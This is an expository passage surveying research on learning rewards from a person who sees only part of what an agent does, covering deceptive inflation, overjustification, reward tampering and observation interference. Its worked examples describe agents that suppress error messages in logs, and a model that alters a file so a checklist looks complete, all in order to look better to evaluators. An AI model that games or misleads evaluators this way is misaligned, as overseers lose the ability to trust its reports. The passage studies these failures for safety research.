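The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to the rating of every action. Uesato and colleagues consider this assumption too strong for many real settings. Suppose tampering adds 10 only when the person is rating tampering itself. If the robot tampers with probability p, the average observed rating is 10p for tampering and 1 for watering. Training then makes tampering less common if p is below 0.1 and more common if p is above 0.1. Uesato and colleagues suggest that a weaker guarantee might hold when tampering is rare enough, but they leave the proof to future work. If tampering replaced every rating with a constant, the ratings would contain no information, so no method could learn from them.

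The experiments also used an approval signal that would be hard to get from people. It came from a neural network that had already learned the task from the true rewards, and each agent trained for roughly 100 million steps. A real supervisor would have to predict the long-term effects of actions that the agent often didn't take, which may be harder than judging what it did. Independent draws also don't correct approval that was already wrong, for example because the person saw only part of the situation.

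## Learning from a person who sees only part of what happened

If a robot's only feedback comes from an owner who glances at the houseplants from the doorway, the robot will learn to grow plants that look good from there, even if their roots are waterlogged.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this problem for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a person compares two courses of events and picks the better one. Earlier theory assumed that the person saw both in full. If so, unlimited comparisons determine the return of every course of events up to a constant, which is enough to find the best policy.

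### How the person judges

A *state sequence* s is the full record of the states the agent passed through. Its true return is G(s). The person sees only an *observation sequence* o, such as a log file or a video from one angle. From this she forms a belief B(s | o), which gives a probability to each state sequence that might have occurred. Her estimate of the return is the average under that belief:

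(BG)(o) = Σ B(s | o) G(s).

We can write her beliefs as a matrix B, with a row for each observation sequence and a column for each state sequence. Multiplying B by the vector of true returns gives her estimates.

Her choices are noisy, like those of the Boltzmann learner described earlier. She prefers o to o′ with probability

1/(1 + e^(−βd)), where d = (BG)(o) − (BG)(o′).

With β = 1, she picks the option she rates higher 88% of the time if her estimates differ by 2, and picks each option half the time if they are equal. Her beliefs don't have to follow Bayes' rule. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that real people don't choose this way, but consider the assumption optimistic and expect real feedback to cause problems at least as bad.

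### What ordinary training maximises

Ordinary training assumes that the person saw everything, so it treats her estimate as the return of whatever really happened. Suppose each state always produces the same observation, and let O(s) be what she sees when s occurs. With unlimited comparisons, the learned return function is then, up to a constant,

G_obs(s) = (BG)(O(s)).

The resulting policy maximises how good its behaviour looks to her (J_obs, the average of G_obs) instead of the average true return, J.

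If the person knew the agent's exact policy and reasoned perfectly about the environment, her estimate of the policy's expected return would equal the true value, because she could calculate it without observing anything. Lang and colleagues regard this case as unrealistic.

The *overestimation error* of a state sequence is the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, or zero if it doesn't. The *underestimation error* is the amount by which G exceeds G_obs, or zero. If E⁺ and E⁻ are the averages of these errors under a policy, then

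J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻.

Compared with a reference policy, a policy shows *deceptive inflation* if it has a higher E⁺ and a higher J_obs, meaning that the person overestimates it more and it looks better to them. It shows *overjustification* if it has a lower E⁻ and a lower J, meaning that the person underestimates it less but its true return is lower. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much work she did, which leaves no time to plan the next week.

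Lang and colleagues prove that these are the only ways for training to go wrong in this model. Suppose one policy looks the best but isn't, and the truly best policy doesn't look the best. Compared with the truly best policy, the one that looks best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. It has a higher J_obs and a lower J, so its E⁺ − E⁻ must be higher, which requires a higher E⁺ or a lower E⁻. Neither definition requires the agent to have an intent to deceive.

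### The failed installation

In their main example, an agent installs the drivers for a graphics card and can then try to install CUDA, a toolkit for running programs on the card. The reward is 1 for the drivers, 10 for a working copy of CUDA, and −5 for a failed attempt, or −6 if the agent suppresses the error message. The person sees only a log, which shows every success. If the agent suppresses the error message, a failed attempt leaves the same log as not trying.

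Suppose the person sees a log that ends after the drivers and thinks there is a 50% chance that the agent hid a failure. Her estimate of the return is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (1 − 6) = −2. A visible failure has a return of 1 − 5 = −4, so the hidden failure looks better by 2 when it is actually worse by 1. With β = 1, she prefers the hidden failure 88% of the time, but would prefer it only 27% of the time if she could see everything.

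The table gives the expected returns for two cases. In the first, the chance that CUDA installs successfully and the person's suspicion of a hidden failure are both 50%. In the second, the chance of success is 10% and her suspicion is 90%.

| After installing the drivers | True return, case 1 | Apparent return, case 1 | True return, case 2 | Apparent return, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
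| Try, with normal logging | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try, with errors suppressed | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first case, training produces an agent that suppresses errors. This is deceptive inflation, since E⁺ rises from 0 to 1.5. In the second, the agent should stop, but the person would take the short log as a sign of a cover-up. Training therefore produces an agent that attempts an installation that will probably fail, to show that it has nothing to hide. This is overjustification, because E⁻ falls from 5.4 to 0 and the true return falls from 1 to −2.5.

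Making the evaluator more suspicious solves the problem only in some cases. With these rewards, suspicion above 5/6 makes normal logging look better than suppressing errors. But if the chance of success is above zero and below a third, ordinary training never finds the best policy, however suspicious the evaluator is.

An agent can also benefit from trust without hiding anything. In another example, the agent has installed Python and can then try to install NumPy, a numerical library. Success is worth 5 and failure −1, and the default log records only failures. The agent can make the log record successes too, but the extra output reduces the value of success to 4. If the chance of success is 50%, trying is worth 2 on average with the default log and 1.5 with the longer one, while not trying is worth 0.

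Suppose the person sees nothing about NumPy in the log and is 90% confident that the agent installed it. Not trying to install it then looks worth 4.5 to her, so training produces an agent that doesn't try, which is a case of both deceptive inflation and overjustification. If she is only 10% confident, training produces an agent that chooses the longer log and loses 0.5 in true return.

Lang and colleagues trained agents on these tasks with a simulated person. In the CUDA task, the agents switched behaviour exactly where the theory predicted. In the NumPy task, the results matched the predictions in all but four settings. Each task has only a handful of states, so the experiments confirm the calculations but can't show how often the same thing happens in larger systems.

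### What perfect feedback leaves open

A designer who knows what the person sees and believes can do better. The learner can look for a return function whose averages under her beliefs explain her choices, instead of assuming that she saw everything. Lang and colleagues prove that the return functions that fit unlimited comparisons perfectly are exactly those of the form

G + G′ + c,

where c is a constant, BG′ = 0, and some reward function on states produces G′. They call the set of possible G′ the *ambiguity*. If it contains only zero, the feedback determines the best policy. Otherwise, the learner may be unable to tell a good return function from a terrible one.

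The example of the owner in the doorway shows how the ambiguity can do harm. Suppose a plant can end up healthy, waterlogged or wilted, and the designer may assign any reward to each outcome.

| | Healthy | Waterlogged | Wilted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief on seeing green leaves | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Belief on seeing brown leaves | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| True return | 5 | −5 | 0 |
| Another return that fits | 1 | 11 | 0 |

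The owner's estimate for green leaves is 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 5 = 3. With the return function in the last row, it would be 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 11, which is also 3. Both functions give 0 for brown leaves, so they predict the same choices. A robot that learned the second function would waterlog every plant, for a true return of −5 instead of 5. Further comparisons of this kind wouldn't correct it.

Now suppose the owner watches the robot on a camera that works only on the first of two days. Each day the robot either tends the plant, for a reward of w, or neglects it, for a reward of n. The owner thinks the robot is equally likely to do either on the second day. We ignore discounting.

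| | Tend, tend | Tend, neglect | Neglect, tend | Neglect, neglect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief on seeing it tend | ½ | ½ | 0 | 0 |
| Belief on seeing it neglect | 0 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| Return | 2w | w + n | n + w | 2n |

Her beliefs again make some changes to the returns undetectable, such as adding 1 to each return in the first column and subtracting 1 from each in the second. But no values of w and n could produce that change, because the same two rewards determine all four returns. Her estimates are 1.5w + 0.5n and 0.5w + 1.5n, which differ by w − n. If her choices reveal a difference of 1, the robot can infer that tending is worth 1 more than neglect on either day, even though she never sees the second day.

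### When the belief model is wrong

In practice, the designer knows the person's beliefs only roughly. Lang and colleagues prove that if the ambiguity is zero and the error in the belief matrix is small enough, the resulting error in the inferred returns is at most a fixed multiple of the error in the matrix. The multiplier depends on the matrix and can be large.

To see why, suppose the owner believes with probability a that the robot will repeat its first-day behaviour on the second day. Her two estimates then differ by 2a(w − n). Let the true value of w − n be 1. If a is 0.8 but the designer assumes 0.76, the learner infers 1.6/1.52, or about 1.05. If a is 0.05 but the designer assumes 0.01, the learner infers 0.1/0.02 = 5, and the robot would give up another task worth 3 to tend the plant. The designer's error is 0.04 both times, but when a is close to zero, the owner's two estimates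 are nearly equal, so the learner has to scale up a tiny difference.

Lang and colleagues also tested learners that knew the simulated person's beliefs exactly. In four settings of the software tasks, ordinary training never found the best policy. The learner with the correct beliefs found it in three settings but still suppressed errors in the fourth.

That happened because a successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppresses errors. Suppose the person sees a success and thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent suppressed errors. If the reward for success with suppression rose from 10 to 100, and the reward for ordinary success fell from 10 to 0, the average reward she expects would still be 10. Ambiguity also remained in one of the three successful settings, and Lang and colleagues attribute the success there to luck. They also construct a case in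 which some return functions that fit the feedback perfectly lead to worse policies than ordinary training does. A learner therefore also needs a sensible way to choose among the functions that fit, such as acting cautiously where they disagree.

### Beliefs about features

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, assume that people think about *features*, such as whether a plant's roots are sound, since nobody forms probabilities over every possible sequence of states in a complicated environment. Each sequence of states has a true strength for each feature, and the person forms beliefs about these strengths from what she observes. The true return is the sum of the true strengths, each multiplied by the value of its feature, and the person's rating is the same sum calculated with the strengths she believes in.

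Suppose the features are sound leaves, worth a, and sound roots, worth b. When the owner sees green leaves from the doorway, she credits the plant with a full unit of sound leaves and half a unit of sound roots, and rates it 4. So a + 0.5b = 4. This fits a = 1 and b = 6, but it also fits a = 5 and b = −2, which would make rotten roots desirable. Then she sees a green plant with its rotten roots exposed and rates it 1. So a = 1 and b = 6. The robot can infer that a healthy plant is worth 7 and a waterlogged one 1, even when the owner would see both only from the doorway.

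Lang and Forré prove that this works whenever the feature strengths of every possible course of events are weighted sums of the strengths the person believes are present when she sees some set of observations. The weights may be negative. In the example, the healthy plant's strengths are twice those of the doorway view minus those of the unpotted plant, so its value is 2 × 4 − 1 = 7. The designer can therefore choose observations that the person judges well, instead of asking her to judge everything the agent does.

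The designer still has to know the features and what the person believes about them. A model with a single feature called "goodness" would fit any feedback, but specifying it would require already knowing the return function. The model need not be exact, however, because a suitable linear translation between features is enough, as mentioned earlier. Lang and Forré suggest building the features from the internal representations of large AI models, but leave this to future experiments.

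### When the learner can't see the state either

In the work of Lang and colleagues, the agent sees the whole state and only the person's view is limited. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) studies a learner that can't see the state. The learner estimates the state by Bayes' rule, using a POMDP learned from data, and then fits a reward model to a person's comparisons. Errors in the POMDP cause errors in the estimated states, which distort the reward model.

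Zolnouri and Cayci show that the errors in the estimated states stay under control if

α = (1 − κ_P)(4 − 3κ_Φ) < 1.

Here κ_P measures how much the next-state probabilities overlap when the same action is taken in two different states, and κ_Φ measures how much the observations from two states overlap. Each is the smallest overlap across all pairs of states and all models the learner considers. If the POMDP introduces an error of at most c at each step, the expected error after t steps is at most c(1 − αᵗ)/(1 − α). With κ_P = 0.8 and κ_Φ = 0.5, α is 0.5 and the expected error never exceeds 2c.

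The condition is hard to meet when the hidden state changes slowly. Suppose a wet plant has a 90% chance of staying wet if the robot waits, while a dry one stays dry. Then κ_P is at most 0.1. If κ_Φ is 0.5, α is at least 2.25 and the theorem gives no guarantee. A user's goals, one of the hidden states Zolnouri and Cayci consider, may also change slowly. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a learner might still do well when it isn't met.

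Zolnouri and Cayci's bound on the error in the reward model has three parts. One shrinks as the person makes more comparisons. Another comes from the POMDP's errors, and more comparisons don't remove it if the POMDP stays fixed. The third comes from *regularisation*, an adjustment that keeps the estimate stable when the data contain too little information. Zolnouri and Cayci support the theory with synthetic experiments only.

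### Feedback that depends on the person's mood

*A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF* (Kausik, Mutti and colleagues, 2024) models feedback that depends on a person's internal state, such as frustration or confidence. For example, an owner frustrated at having just stepped in a puddle may frown at whatever the robot does next. The agent sees the state of the environment but not the person's internal state, which can depend on everything that has happened so far.

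An agent that considers only the present state can then lose reward forever. In an example adapted from theirs, each episode has three steps. The environment starts in state 1 and is equally likely to be in state 1 or 2 at each later step. The person is satisfied, for a reward of 1, only if the agent takes action B until state 2 first appears and action A from then on. When the environment is in state 1 at the last step, the agent should choose A if state 2 appeared at the second step and B if it didn't. Each case occurs in a quarter of episodes, and an agent without memory can't tell them apart, so its average reward is at most 0.75. An agent with memory can always earn 1, so the first agent's regret grows by at least 0.25 per episode.

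Remembering everything is inefficient, because the number of histories grows exponentially. With 10 states and 4 actions, there are about 100 million possible histories of five steps. Kausik and colleagues use the fact that the next state of the environment depends only on its present state and the action. Apart from logarithms, the regret of one of their algorithms over T episodes is at most of order

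(pS√(HA) + Σ√(d_E d_C)) × √T.

S, A and H are the numbers of states, actions and steps. The person gives feedback at p of the steps, and the sum is over those p steps. d_E describes how hard it is to tell the candidate reward functions apart, and d_C describes how many there are. The √T growth matches that of the easy class of partial monitoring problems.

The second term can still be very large. Kausik and colleagues use the example of a combination lock that may click when all the digits so far are right. With six digits and ten options for each, an agent that gets feedback only at the end has a regret of at least order √(10⁶T), whatever algorithm it uses. If the lock clicks after each correct digit, the agent can learn one digit at a time. The measure of the problem's difficulty then falls from about a million to 10 for a different algorithm, which learns long-run values directly.

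Comparisons create a further problem. If an agent shows the person two policies and tries to make her preference for the first as strong as possible, it will pair the best policy with the worst. If their returns are 10 and 0, the average is 5, so the agent loses 5 per comparison even after it has learned which policy is best. Kausik and colleagues restore the √T rate by choosing both policies from those that might still be optimal and picking the pair whose difference is most uncertain.

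These theorems come without experiments, and they assume that the internal state is a fixed function of the history and that the true reward function is among the candidates. The model also treats the person's satisfaction, including the effect of her mood, as the true reward. If the puddle only distorts the owner's judgement of the plants, an agent that maximises her satisfaction pursues the wrong goal.

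### When a helpful assistant hides information

An agent may hide information even when it has the right goal. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) extends cooperative inverse reinforcement learning to cases where the person and the assistant may each see only part of the state. Both still want to maximise the same reward. An action *interferes* with the person's observations if another action would have the same effects on the world and the reward but give her more information.

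Such an assistant can have reason to reveal errors. Suppose an installation succeeds half the time, and the person then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the software works and −2 if it doesn't. Without a log, she should decline, for a return of 0. If the assistant turns on logging, she runs the experiment only when the installation has worked, for an average return of 0.5. Emmons and colleagues prove that if the person knows everything the assistant knows, the assistant can always act optimally without interfering.

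An assistant with private knowledge may need to interfere with what a person sees. In one example, a person chooses from a list of software versions, and only the assistant knows which ones are compatible with her system. If two of five are compatible and she picks at random, she succeeds 40% of the time. If the assistant removes the other three from the list, she always succeeds. Each removal hides an available version, but if she knows the assistant's policy, the shorter list also shows her which versions are compatible. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant doesn't interfere, if we judge interference by the information its whole policy provides and not by each action separately. The assistant also wouldn't need to edit the list if it could send the person unlimited messages without penalty.

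The assistant may also interfere to learn what the person wants. Suppose she cares a lot about whether a computer is built for graphics processing, but the two on offer differ only in a minor way. Her choice between them reveals nothing about that preference. If the assistant misdescribes one as a graphics machine, her choice reveals the preference, which the assistant can use in later decisions. The assistant no longer has this reason to interfere if it and the person can communicate freely.

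Less information may help a person who makes mistakes. Suppose one of two commands is worth 0 and the other is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. A short summary tells the person which is better, while the full manual also gives the exact value. With β = 1, she earns about 3.93 on average with the summary, because she chooses between expected values of 4 and 0. With the manual, she earns about 3.86, because she makes more mistakes when the better command is worth only 1. The difference is small and depends on the assumption that people make more mistakes when less is at stake.

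Emmons and colleagues also simulated a person choosing among products when she and the assistant each knew things about the products that the other didn't. Hiding products from her let the assistant convey what it knew, but it also removed some of her own information. The more private information the assistant had, the more it gained by hiding products.

None of this justifies hiding errors to win approval. The assistant in these games maximises the true reward, whereas ordinary training from comparisons maximises how good the behaviour looks. A person who saw only one edited list might not be able to tell which kind of agent produced it.

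### Evidence from real evaluators

Real people do misjudge what they see. Lang and Forré describe a 2017 experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. The viewers sometimes gave positive feedback when the hand was only in front of the ball, because it looked as if the hand was holding it. Lang and Forré also cite *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), in which language models led evaluators with limited time or expertise to overrate the models' answers to questions and programming tasks. The belief model also covers such cases, where a person can misjudge something in full view.

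Other demonstrations use artificial evaluators. In one that Lang and Forré describe, a language model changed a file without the evaluator's knowledge and made a checklist appear complete. This shows that a model can exploit what an evaluator doesn't see, but it doesn't show how often a person would miss the change.

Evidence about deployed systems is less direct. Lang and colleagues point out that ChatGPT's users could rate its answers without seeing the web pages it had read, and that OpenAI's privacy policy allowed the company to train models on such feedback, so the conditions for the problem exist outside the laboratory. The researchers also cite OpenAI's system card for o1, which reports that the model sometimes knowingly gave false information or left out something important. This doesn't establish that evaluators' limited view during training caused the misleading behaviour.
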